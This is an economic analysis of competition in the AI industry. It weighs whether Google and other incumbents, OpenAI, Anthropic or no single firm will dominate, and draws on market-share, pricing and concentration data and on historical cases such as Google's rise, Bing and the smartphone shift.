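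But Thompson thinks Meta and Microsoft are the best placed to win, because they already reach nearly every consumer and nearly every employee. This is a problem for OpenAI's supporters, because Thompson made the best-known argument for a new consumer platform and now forecasts that two incumbents will own it. He was also puzzled by Google's absence from the contest. OpenAI has an agent called Dots, and Thompson called the product at its developer conference that month "pretty confusing", though he saw more vision in it than first appeared.

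The agent's owner will also need shops to cooperate. Amazon blocked Muse from its site within weeks of Muse's launch. Thompson thought the two companies could still reach a deal, but Amazon has warehouses and a delivery network that no agent can replace, so it can hold out for good terms.

OpenAI has the largest audience of any AI company, but its lead is narrowing. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services at 64.5% in the middle of the year, down from 86.7% twelve months earlier. ChatGPT gained users over the same period. But to replace Google, a firm would have to become most people's one starting point, and users were spreading across more services.

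OpenAI's more urgent problem is money. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) report in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* that when the company filed for a stock market listing in June, investors had valued it at $852 billion and it had reportedly missed internal targets for revenue and users. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, then told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of weekly users and to plan six months ahead instead of two years, writing that user numbers "require a second step to turn into revenue".

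Google and Facebook both built their audiences for years before they earned much from them. OpenAI already sells advertising, which it says is growing fast, and it still plans to add users. But it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so it has less time than they had to earn money from its audience.

OpenAI has moved toward business customers. In May it formed a company to install AI in other firms, and in July it rebuilt ChatGPT around Codex, its coding agent. Stratechery asked whether OpenAI was giving up the chat market it created. OpenAI's business run rate doubled in the third quarter, which puts it in more direct competition with Anthropic.

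### Anthropic's route through businesses and software

Anthropic could become a dominant firm without taking any searches from Google. PitchBook (2026), in a note on Anthropic's planned listing, put the company's revenue run rate at $47 billion in June, with 80% coming from businesses and more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. PitchBook judged that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers through coding, which is usually the first use companies buy AI for.

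This is a nearly textbook case of indirect entry. AI coding agents were a new market with no incumbent to dislodge. A company that has given Claude access to its files and trusts it with code can next try it on reports, spreadsheets and customer records, where Microsoft and Salesforce are the incumbents.

Those firms have a replacement effect of their own, because most office software is priced per user. Suppose a company pays its supplier $30 a month for each of 100 employees, or $3,000. If an AI agent lets 60 people do the same work, the supplier's income falls to $1,800, and it has to charge $1,200 for the agent to make up the loss. Anthropic has none of that income to lose, so if it charges $500 for an agent, its income rises by $500. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, plans to charge a steep premium to make its main product available inside Claude. Thompson called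 the plan a cash grab, since agents can now operate ordinary software through its screens and people may have no reason to open it themselves.

Older software firms have kept growing so far. Stripe, a payments company that sponsors Stratechery, tracked 72,000 subscription software businesses that don't sell AI and found their revenue rising by more than 30% a year, even as fear of AI drove down software shares. Some of the fastest growth came from the youngest firms, so the big established suppliers are probably growing more slowly than the group as a whole.

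Anthropic's hold on its customers is uncertain too. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model use files and other programs. In March Thompson argued that the two work best when one company designs both, which would send the profits to Anthropic and OpenAI. By September he was less sure, drawing on another of Christensen's ideas, that customers prefer a tightly integrated product until products are good enough, and then start to care about convenience and choice.

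Microsoft had built an expensive business package around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. It has since moved to its own harness, which lets customers choose among several models. Anthropic also tried to require customers of its Fable model to let it keep their data for at least a month. Many objected and usage stayed fairly low, and Anthropic dropped the condition in the next version. Its revenue kept growing fast, so these customers were mostly not leaving the company, but they were willing to go without its best model because of contract terms.

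## The case that no firm will dominate

Customers who give up the best model over a contract term must think another will do nearly as well, and the third forecast, that no firm will dominate, builds on this. If several firms sell models that do the same job, buyers take the cheapest, and each seller has a reason to undercut the others. Suppose two firms can each answer a batch of questions at a cost of $1, and both charge $5. The first to charge $4.90 wins all the customers, the other drops to $4.80, and they keep cutting until the price is near $1. Economists call a product a commodity when buyers choose it on price in this way. Users then keep most of the gain, and neither an incumbent nor a challenger earns much from its model.

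### The leaked memo of 2023

In April 2023 a senior Google engineer circulated a document inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could win the AI race. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after someone shared it on a public chat server. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau and traced the word "moat" to the investor Warren Buffett, who uses it to mean an advantage that keeps competitors away.

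Sernau wrote a month after Meta's Llama leaked. Outsiders had found that they could adapt the model in less than a day for about $100 by using a small add-on instead of retraining it. When Berkeley researchers asked people to compare one such model with ChatGPT, people preferred the adapted model or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and that open models, which anyone can download and run, would eventually overtake OpenAI's.

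People did pay, as the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic show. But Sernau was right that others would keep catching up. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tested the memo's claim with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Open models matched the test scores of the best closed ones within three to six months. Closed models cost about six times as much, but they still handled 80% of the tokens (the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge) and earned more than 95% of the revenue.

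Many of those customers could have paid less for an open model that scored better. If they had all switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Nagle and Yue couldn't tell whether the cause was habit, brand, distrust of foreign developers or qualities that the tests don't measure.

Usage has since moved towards Sernau's forecast. By July 2026, Chinese open models accounted for about 66% of usage on OpenRouter, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI industry. Revenue has probably moved less. If the remaining third of usage went to closed models at six times the price, those models would still bring in three-quarters of the revenue.

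### How little innovators usually keep

The history of innovation supports this forecast better than the memo does. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

Nordhaus used national statistics on nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving, unless competition forces the price down. If innovators usually kept the saving, profits above a normal return on capital would have risen along with productivity, but they rose very little. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

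If an invention saves $100 every year, by his figures the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. At a 9% annual discount rate, the innovator's income is worth about 2.2% of the total saving.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the gains from their innovations. In the title's analogy, an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold grows rich only until others learn to do it too and gold becomes cheap.

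The 2.2% is an average over the whole economy, though, so a few firms can still be very profitable. Suppose 100 inventions are each worth $100 to society. If 98 inventors keep $1 each and two keep $60 each, inventors as a group keep $218 out of $10,000, or about 2.2%. Google's search engine was surely one of the exceptions. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that AI companies as a group will keep much of the gain, but it doesn't rule out one firm that does.

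An early estimate for AI gives companies a somewhat larger share. The blogger stevenc81 writes in *What AI is actually worth* that a Stanford team put Americans' gain from generative AI in 2024 at $97 billion, against about $7 billion in American revenue for the companies. That would make the companies' share about 7%. The blogger thinks the $97 billion is five to ten times too high, which would raise their share to between a quarter and two-fifths. Even then, users would get most of the gain, and the companies' share is revenue rather than profit.

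### Do customers treat models as interchangeable?

If all AI models competed for the same customers, a better or cheaper model would quickly take customers from all its rivals. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for this pattern by tracking daily use of competing models on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models hardly changed. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew very fast without any obvious drop in the use of rival models.

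Customers also stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens even when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and beat Claude's basic version on a coding test by 72.9% to 60.4%. People evidently prefer different models for reasons the tests don't capture. The comparison is weak because anything else that happened around a release, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, would distort it.

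Fradkin found that popular apps used several models at once, which economists call multihoming. But an app has many users, each of whom may stick to one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual firms on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their work to a single model, so they were probably trying out the others. OpenAI made nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time, so some firms must have been using two OpenAI models rather than models from competing suppliers.

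Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December had existed in February. Customers stay with a model for some months and then move, often to the same company's next model. This pattern makes a lasting monopoly difficult, but it also lets a company with a popular model charge well above the cheapest price.

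### What has happened to prices

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, became about a thousand times cheaper in two years. Epoch AI measured declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. It also gives a more cautious estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice.

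Yet the average price customers paid on OpenRouter barely changed during 2025, staying at about $1 per million input tokens, because they kept moving to better models. A company could still charge for its newest model while last year's became nearly worthless.

In the summer of 2026, prices fell on current models too. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Woolf (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reported that business customers said open models and the cheaper releases were helping them control costs.

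Competition was weaker among the top models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the same $5 price as the model it replaced, and the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in May that the price of Google's models was tripling each year.

After an 80% price cut, revenue stays level only if use rises fivefold. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company hosting an open model cut its price by 10%, use of its service rose by about 11%. Some of that increase came from other hosts, so total spending probably fell in the short run. Over longer periods, use has grown much faster. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in a week of late November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

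Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that the price war might hurt margins but was increasing demand. OpenAI's revenue is consistent with both effects, since it jumped in the quarter of the price cuts and then levelled off.

Prices can't stay forever near the cost of running a model, because companies would then never recover the cost of training the next one. Some would stop training, and the rest could charge more. A long price war would therefore more likely leave a handful of firms, with enough competition to keep profits modest.

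### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 5,200. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800.

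For July 2026, Akimitsu calculated concentration scores of about 1,150 for model use on OpenRouter, where the largest provider had a 19% share, and 1,410 for cloud computing, where the top three firms had 63%. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, about nine for models and seven for cloud. The score for models is a little too low because Akimitsu left out the squared shares of the smallest providers.

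The overall score also combines very different uses. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 within programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 in translation. A customer who needs help with one task may therefore have fewer alternatives than the overall score suggests.

OpenRouter is a poor guide to what the public uses. Its data exclude use of the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. Its customers are developers who chose a service that makes switching between models easy, and by November 2026 automated agents sent 79% of its tokens. Nagle and Yue estimate its share of the market for running models at just under 1%.

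The consumer chatbot market looks much more concentrated. ChatGPT had 64.5% of web traffic to AI services in mid-2026, according to PitchBook. That share alone adds 4,160 points to the index, more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. A year earlier, ChatGPT's share added about 7,500, so the market is becoming less concentrated, as this forecast expects, but from a very high level.

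Even if models were interchangeable, one firm could still dominate search, because by Teece's reasoning the profit would go to whoever has the users and advertisers. Sernau made a similar point in the memo, advising Google to publish its own models and profit from the products that grew up around them, as it had with Android and Chrome.

Users can lose from competition as well. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two platforms and two equal groups of users. At first each platform offers a different model, and users' average satisfaction is 0.85. Then a third model appears that suits both groups fairly well. Both platforms adopt it to win more users, and the average falls to 0.84 because users can no longer choose between different models. The loss is small and the numbers are invented, but the example shows that adding a model to the market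 can leave users with less choice.

### New small firms

Generative AI may also weaken large firms by making it easier to start small ones. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres. Within each city, they compared how the number of new firms changed after ChatGPT's release in cells where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s and in cells where nobody had. Because the comparison is within cities, a citywide boom or new policy would not distort the result.

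Cells with AI patents each gained about five extra firms per quarter, or 51,000 nationwide, 6.0% of all new firms. Small firms, those with registered capital under 1 million yuan, accounted for the entire increase, and the number of new large firms fell. Cai and colleagues found little effect when they repeated the comparison with patents unrelated to AI, so it is less likely that the increase simply reflects more inventive neighbourhoods.

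But registering a firm is easy, and the study doesn't show how many of these firms earned anything. Many were in retail and business services and use AI but don't sell it, and thousands of such firms could depend on the same two or three suppliers. Large firms are also ahead in using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of American firms used it, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

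### Will chip and cloud suppliers keep the profit?

A variant of this forecast agrees that model companies will compete their profits away but expects their suppliers, which face much less competition, to capture the gains. Akimitsu found that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI processors, that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and that three companies make all the specialised memory. The HHI is 8,100 for packaging and 4,174 for memory.

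A supplier's price matters more when it makes up a larger share of the buyer's costs. If processors make up 40% of the cost of running a model, a 10% rise in their price adds 4% to the total. The model company has to absorb the increase if its rivals won't raise their prices too.

Suppliers are earning a lot, as the tripling of Google Cloud's operating income shows. But some of their income comes from companies such as OpenAI that are spending investors' money. If models never earn back what they cost, that spending will shrink, and so will the suppliers' profits. Large buyers are also trying to rely less on the dominant firm's processors. Google designs its own, and Anthropic has promised to spend heavily on Amazon's.

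The cloud half of the variant is a version of the first forecast, because the largest cloud companies are incumbents. Expensive processors would also hurt OpenAI more than Google, which can run its search answers on its own chips, although those chips need the same scarce memory and packaging.

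## What earlier platform entries show

People who expect a new firm to dominate often cite Google, which overtook the search engines of the 1990s, while those who back the incumbents often cite Bing, on which Microsoft spent billions of dollars without doing Google much harm. The cases are easier to compare if we ask of each what the entrant did differently, why the leader didn't copy it in time, who paid to put the new product in front of people, and how long the change took.

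### Google's rise, 1998 to 2004

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in September 1998, when web users already had many search engines. AltaVista, which the computer maker Digital Equipment had launched in 1995, ranked pages largely by the words on them. Yahoo employed editors who sorted websites into a directory. Google also used links, through a formula called PageRank that gave a page a higher score if many other pages linked to it, especially if those pages scored well themselves. A website's owner could fill a page with popular words but couldn't easily persuade good sites to link to it, so Google's results were harder to manipulate and often much better.

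The leading sites could have worked on link analysis too, but it would have done little for their business. They were portals, which offered news, email, shopping and search together, and they earned most of their money from banner ads. A portal earned more the longer people stayed, and good search sends people away. AltaVista also changed owners twice in two years and spent heavily on becoming a portal. Yahoo bought search from a supplier, and in June 2000 it chose Google.

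No firm dominated the market that Google entered. Sheu and Carley (2001), in *Monopoly Power on the Web*, measured the share of web users who visited each of the 19 search sites that the ratings firm Nielsen/NetRatings tracked in June 2000. Yahoo reached 47%, Microsoft's MSN 36%, Go 19%, and Netscape 15%. Because people used several sites, Sheu and Carley scaled the 19 shares to add up to 100%, which gave the four largest sites 58% of the market. The HHI, an index of market concentration, averaged 1,163 over the year. Today, Google's share of searches, roughly 90%, contributes about 8,100 points by itself. The 2000 calculation counts visits rather than searches, and many of Yahoo's visitors came for their email, but it gives no sign that Google displaced an entrenched monopolist.

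The same paper shows how little the state of the market in 2000 revealed about its future. Barriers to entry looked high because the web was growing faster than anyone could index it and people would not want to give up their email accounts. Older sites also had larger audiences. Google wasn't among the eleven largest sites, and Sheu and Carley expected that if only a few sites survived, Yahoo would be one of them, perhaps with MSN and Netscape.

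Under their contract, Yahoo paid Google for search results and gave it a large audience. The fees were less than 3% of Google's net revenue by 2003, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google IPO To Happen, Files For Public Offering*, but many of Yahoo's users learned that the results came from Google. Yahoo switched to its own search engine in February 2004, too late to affect Google much.

Google took its way of making money from another rival, GoTo, which was later renamed Overture. In 1997 GoTo began selling places on search pages by the click. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes the earlier system, in which advertisers paid a flat fee per thousand showings of a banner ad. Salespeople negotiated each contract individually, typically for a few thousand dollars a month. Overture let any business pick a keyword,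 bid whatever it liked and pay only when somebody clicked. Yahoo and MSN both used its ads.

The flaw in Overture's auction was that winners paid their own bids. Suppose a page has two places for ads, with the upper getting 200 clicks an hour and the lower 100. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. The second bids $2.01 to beat the third, so the first needs to bid only $2.02 for the top place. The second then bids $2.03, the first answers with $2.04, and so on. At about $3, the second advertiser does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the lower place, and the bids start rising again. Advertisers wrote software to do this all day.

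In February 2002, Google introduced an auction in which each advertiser pays just over the next bid down. The three advertisers can now bid $10, $4 and $2 and leave their bids alone. The first pays $4 a click and the second $2, which brings in $1,000 an hour. Under Overture's rules, the same page would earn about $600 to $900 an hour, depending on the stage of the bidding war. Google also weighted bids by quality, which then meant how often people clicked on the ad. This raised revenue, because an ad that bids $1 and gets five clicks per hundred showings earns $5, while one that bids $2 and gets one click earns $2. Overture later copied the pricing rule, but Yahoo, which bought Overture in 2003, still ranked ads by bid alone in 2006.

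Overture was in much the same position as EMI with its scanner. It had invented the product but depended on other companies' websites for its audience. Overture sued Google for infringing its patent. The Los Angeles Times' *Google IPO Filing Leaves Out a Lot* lists the case among the risks Google faced in 2004, and Google settled that August by handing over shares.

In May 2002, the internet provider AOL switched from Overture's ads to Google's. Google won the contract partly by guaranteeing AOL a minimum payment and covering any shortfall if the ads earned less. It struck similar deals with other sites. The shortfalls cost Google about $22 million in 2003, according to figures in its *Form S-1* (2004), the filing for its stock market listing. At the end of that year, Google had promised partner sites $527 million, more than half of its annual net revenue. It could afford the risk because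 its ads earned so much. Net revenue, which excludes the partners' share, rose from $86 million in 2001 to $348 million in 2002 and $962 million in 2003.

Google had done little to promote its brand directly. Google (2004) later said on its website that it had become one of the world's best-known brands "almost entirely through word of mouth". That leaves out its deals with Yahoo and AOL and the Google Toolbar, a search box that people could add to Microsoft's browser.

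Google took about six years after its founding to gain a clear lead with users, and its lead in advertising was still narrow. In April 2004, InternetNews' *Google Files For $2.7B Public Offering* described Overture as close behind and Microsoft as reportedly building a search engine. OpenAI lacks the two advantages that helped Google most. The leaders of 2000 cared little about search and paid a rival to provide it, whereas search is Google's main business and the company has spent four years copying ChatGPT.

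### Microsoft, Facebook and the smartphone

Microsoft became dominant without displacing IBM, the leader in mainframe computers. In 1980 IBM wanted to get a personal computer on sale quickly, so it bought most of the parts from other companies and the operating system from Microsoft, then a firm of a few dozen people. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers. When Compaq and others built machines that could run the IBM PC's programs, they paid Microsoft too, and IBM became one customer among many. IBM's share of the personal computers sold worldwide fell from 12.3% in 1986 to 8.6% in 1996, according to figures collected by Igami (2013) in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*.

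IBM and the other manufacturers had paid to distribute Microsoft's software to customers. IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new operating system, OS/2, but by then people owned programs that ran on Microsoft's. Microsoft's stock market value passed IBM's in early 1993, about eleven years after the first IBM PC went on sale. IBM still has its mainframe business. Amazon, which sells Claude to its own cloud customers, has protected itself better than IBM did, because it owns part of Anthropic.

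Facebook did displace the leading social network, MySpace, but MySpace was itself very young. It was the most popular social network in the United States when News Corporation bought its parent company for $580 million in 2005. Mark Zuckerberg had started Facebook at Harvard a year earlier. Facebook asked people to use their real names and at first admitted only university students, so its members mostly knew one another. Its pages all looked alike and loaded quickly, while MySpace users decorated theirs as they liked.

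MySpace had a financial reason to delay simplifying its pages. In 2006 Google guaranteed its owner, News Corporation, $900 million in advertising revenue if traffic met certain targets, and simpler pages with fewer ads would have put that money at risk. Facebook had no such contract, and its investors funded it while it showed few ads. It spent almost nothing on distribution because users invited their friends. Facebook opened to everyone in September 2006, then passed MySpace worldwide in 2008 and in the United States in 2009. News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

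Nokia is the best example of a long-established leader that fell. It had been the world's largest phone maker since 1998 and sold about half of all smartphones in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. BlackBerry, known for phones with small keyboards, was the favourite of American office workers. The iPhone had a large touchscreen and a full web browser, and in 2008 Apple opened an app store for other companies' software. Later that year the first phone running Android went on sale, and Google let manufacturers use the system for free.

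Nokia's software was designed for phones with keypads, and adapting it took years. BlackBerry made the mistake Christensen had warned about by listening to its best customers, who liked their keyboards. Phone networks paid much of the cost of distributing the new phones by subsidising them, and Google shared its search revenue with companies that sold Android phones. Android overtook Nokia's system around the end of 2010, and three years later Nokia was selling its phone business to Microsoft.

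The speed of this collapse is a reason to doubt that Google is safe. But the phone makers lost to Apple and Google, which were already very large and had money, brands and engineers from neighbouring markets. The nearest equivalent today to Apple in 2007 may be Meta or Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

### Bing and Google+

Microsoft had run a search service since 1998 and relaunched it as Bing in June 2009. The new version had travel and shopping comparisons and a photograph on the front page. Google could easily match anything useful in it, and most people saw no reason to switch.

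Microsoft made Bing the default in its own Internet Explorer browser and also paid for distribution elsewhere. In January 2009 it agreed to pay the phone network Verizon a reported $500 million or more over five years to make Microsoft's search the default on Verizon's phones. That July, Yahoo agreed to use Bing's results in exchange for 88% of the revenue from searches on Yahoo's sites. Microsoft's online division, which included Bing, lost about $2.4 billion in the year to June 2010 and $2.6 billion the following year.

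The spending won Bing some market share, mostly from Yahoo. The research firm comScore put Bing at about 8% of American desktop searches when it launched and about 20% in 2015, while Google stayed at around 65%. Bing had very little of the market on phones, where people were doing more and more of their searching.

Microsoft tried again in February 2023, when it added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to Bing, more than a year before Google released AI Overviews to the American public. Bing's worldwide share was about 3% before the relaunch and about 4% two years later, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter. The test was imperfect because the chatbot was erratic at first, but ChatGPT used similar models, made similar mistakes and still gained hundreds of millions of users in the same period. People evidently adopted the technology as a new product much more readily than they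 switched search engines to get it.

Google+ is a warning against assuming that Google's existing audience will decide who wins in AI. Google launched this social network in June 2011, when Facebook had led the market for about three years. Google+ let people sort their friends into "circles" and hold group video calls, and Facebook soon improved its own friend lists and added video calling. Google promoted the network in its other products, tied part of employees' bonuses to success in social products, and in 2013 began requiring a Google+ account to comment on YouTube.

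Google's promotion of Google+ produced hundreds of millions of accounts but very little use, because people's friends were on Facebook. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. The Gemini app gained some of its users through the same kind of promotion, so its user count is weaker evidence of people's habits than it seems. Unlike a social network, however, an assistant is useful to someone whose friends all use a different one.

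### New sellers of advertising

Amazon and TikTok both built large advertising businesses without displacing Google's. Amazon lets sellers bid for places in the search results on its own site. The auctions resemble Google's, but Amazon knows what people bought and can sell them the product on the same page. Google ran shopping services for years but lacked the warehouses and purchase records to match this. Amazon also didn't have to pay for distribution, because shoppers already came to its site.

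In 2018 Amazon reported about $10 billion in a revenue category that was mostly advertising. By 2024 its advertising revenue was $56 billion. Google's search revenue rose by more than twice as much over the same period, from $85 billion to $198 billion, but its share of the two companies' combined total fell from about 89% to 78%.

TikTok's owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, already had a very successful news app in China when it bought Musical.ly, an app popular with American teenagers, in 2017. It merged Musical.ly into TikTok the next year. TikTok chose videos based on what each person had watched, while Facebook and Instagram relied mainly on whom people followed. ByteDance reportedly spent almost $1 billion on advertising in 2018 alone, and it bought many of the ads from the social networks it was competing with. Instagram and YouTube copied the format within about two years, adding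 Reels and Shorts in 2020. This saved their own businesses but didn't stop TikTok, whose advertising revenue outside analysts put at more than $20 billion by 2024.

OpenAI's advertising could follow the same course. Evidently, a company with its own audience and information about buyers that Google lacks can sell tens of billions of dollars of ads within ten years. In both earlier cases, the market grew fast enough for the older sellers to grow too.

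### Studies of pioneers and established firms

Famous cases are a poor sample, and a few researchers have tried to find a better one. In the 1980s, many marketing scholars studied whether the first company to enter a market gains a lasting advantage, and most concluded that it does. In the database they usually used, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%. But the database covered only businesses that still existed and relied on their own descriptions of themselves, and more than half said they had been pioneers.

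Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, went back to publications from each market's early years. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from soap to personal computers, using 450 articles and 125 books. One 1960s magazine described Howard Johnson's as the most successful company in restaurant franchising, a position later readers would assume McDonald's held.

They could identify the first seller in 36 of the categories. Of those pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning the brand had stopped selling in the category, and only four, or 11%, still led. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, or 19% without the failures, so looking only at survivors nearly doubles the apparent advantage of being first. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years.

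The firms that did well were early leaders, Golder and Tellis's term for firms with the largest share while the market was first growing quickly. Only 8% of them failed, and 53% still led when the study ended. On average they entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in the postwar categories. They usually committed far more money than the pioneer to production and marketing.

ChatGPT was not the first chatbot, but it led when the market took off, which makes it an early leader. If the record of products like soap and sewing machines applies, it has about an even chance of still leading the chatbot market decades from now. Google's lead in search would be a separate category. But the categories are hard to define. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because other companies had sold copiers before it, but one could also call it the pioneer of plain-paper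 copying. Likewise, ChatGPT is the leader if the category is chatbots, but a distant follower if the category is looking up information.

The later leaders are also less encouraging for start-ups than the headline finding suggests. General Electric came to lead in dishwashers, Procter & Gamble in disposable nappies, Coca-Cola in diet cola and IBM in personal computers. Each was a large company that entered after a smaller firm had opened the market, then used its factories, brands and shelf space to overtake it. The study measured market share rather than profit, so some of the pioneers that disappeared may have made good money for their owners first.

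*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later analysis of 36 product categories, found that pioneers had lower shares and failed more often where later entrants gained a large benefit from starting with newer technology (vintage effects). Pioneers also did worse in categories where buyers cared most about quality, and better where buyers wanted variety. AI models improve so quickly that a newcomer can start with much better technology than the leader started with, and people who use them for work care a great deal about quality. Both points count against an early lead in models, whether a new firm or an incumbent holds it.

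Evidence on how established firms cope with new technology is more mixed. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, as the industry moved from casting type in hot metal to photographic and then digital methods. Each change made much of the established firms' engineering knowledge obsolete, but their specialised complementary assets were crucial in protecting them. For instance, a printer whose customers expected a particular typeface had good reason to stay with the company that owned it, even if a newcomer's machine was better. This history supports Teece's argument with a century of evidence, though from one small industry. Tripsas warns that looking only at the firms' investment or technical skill would have led people to misjudge the outcome.

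Google's advertisers, defaults and web index are assets of the same kind if they keep their value when answers replace links. The web index surely will, because AI search needs one. Advertisers' years of experience with ads beside a list of links may lose some of its value.

Igami measured the replacement effect in disk drives, the industry on which Christensen built his theory, using 1,378 yearly records of drive manufacturers from an industry directory. In the 2013 draft, only about half of the established firms moved to the next size of drive, and those that did so moved about two years after the newcomers.

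The established firms might have been slow because switching cost them more, because they feared for their existing sales, or both. They also had a reason to hurry, since moving early could discourage newcomers from entering. To separate these forces, Igami modeled the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. In the model, each firm making the old drives chooses each year whether to leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to start making the new ones. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how far buyers treated the two sizes as substitutes, and so how much profit each firm could expect from each choice. Igami then inferred the one-off costs from the choices firms made.

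When the simulated established firms ignore the damage to their old sales, most of the delay disappears. In Igami (2017), the published version, the fear of losing old sales explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers. The established firms held back even though they had lower innovation costs and strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals.

The figure is imprecise because it depends on a simplified model in which firms foresee future demand and costs perfectly, and it was 51% in the draft. The direction is convincing, though, and supports the view that an incumbent can see a change coming, have ample money to respond, and still move late. Google's delay was similar, with AI Overviews reaching the American public about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. But Google belongs to the half that moved, and disk-drive makers that moved had much better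 prospects than those that stayed with the old drives until demand disappeared.

### How often does a challenger win?

The table lists the cases and the time from each entrant's launch until it took the lead, closed or reached the position described.

| Entrant | Leader | Who paid for distribution | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, 1998 | Yahoo, AltaVista | Yahoo, then Google through guarantees | About 6 years | Took the lead; no firm had been dominant |
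| Microsoft, 1981 | IBM | IBM and other PC makers | About 11 years | Dominated PC software; IBM kept mainframes |
| Facebook, 2004 | MySpace | Almost free, through users' invitations | 4 to 5 years | Displaced a young leader |
| iPhone and Android, 2007–08 | Nokia, BlackBerry | Phone networks and Google | 3 to 4 years | Displaced established leaders |
| Bing, 2009 | Google | Microsoft | 17 years so far | Distant second |
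| Google+, 2011 | Facebook | Google | Closed after 8 years | Failed |
| Amazon advertising | Google | No extra cost; shoppers already there | $10 billion to $56 billion in 6 years | Grew beside Google |
| TikTok, 2017 | Facebook, YouTube | ByteDance | Over $20 billion in about 7 years | Grew beside both |

Four of the eight entrants ended up leading the market they had entered, but well-established leaders lost their main business less often. Microsoft, the smartphone makers, Bing, Amazon and TikTok each faced a leader that had been dominant for at least five years, and only the smartphone makers displaced theirs.

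Even one in five is probably too high, because people remember upsets better than failed challenges. Suppose challengers take on established leaders 100 times and win ten times. If historians write about eight of the wins and only five of the 90 losses, a reader will see eight wins in 13 cases and estimate a 62% chance of success, when the actual rate is 10%. The failures that do get attention are usually expensive ones such as Bing.

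In general search, Amazon's A9, Wikia Search, Cuil, DuckDuckGo, Bing, Blekko and Neeva all entered after Google was already the leader, and none came close to displacing it. Seven failures don't prove that success is impossible. If each challenger had had a 35% chance of success, all seven would still have failed about one time in twenty. Most were also tiny, and none had an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's. Some contests are still undecided. Baidu, China's largest search engine, has lost advertising revenue since 2023 and may eventually lose its lead.

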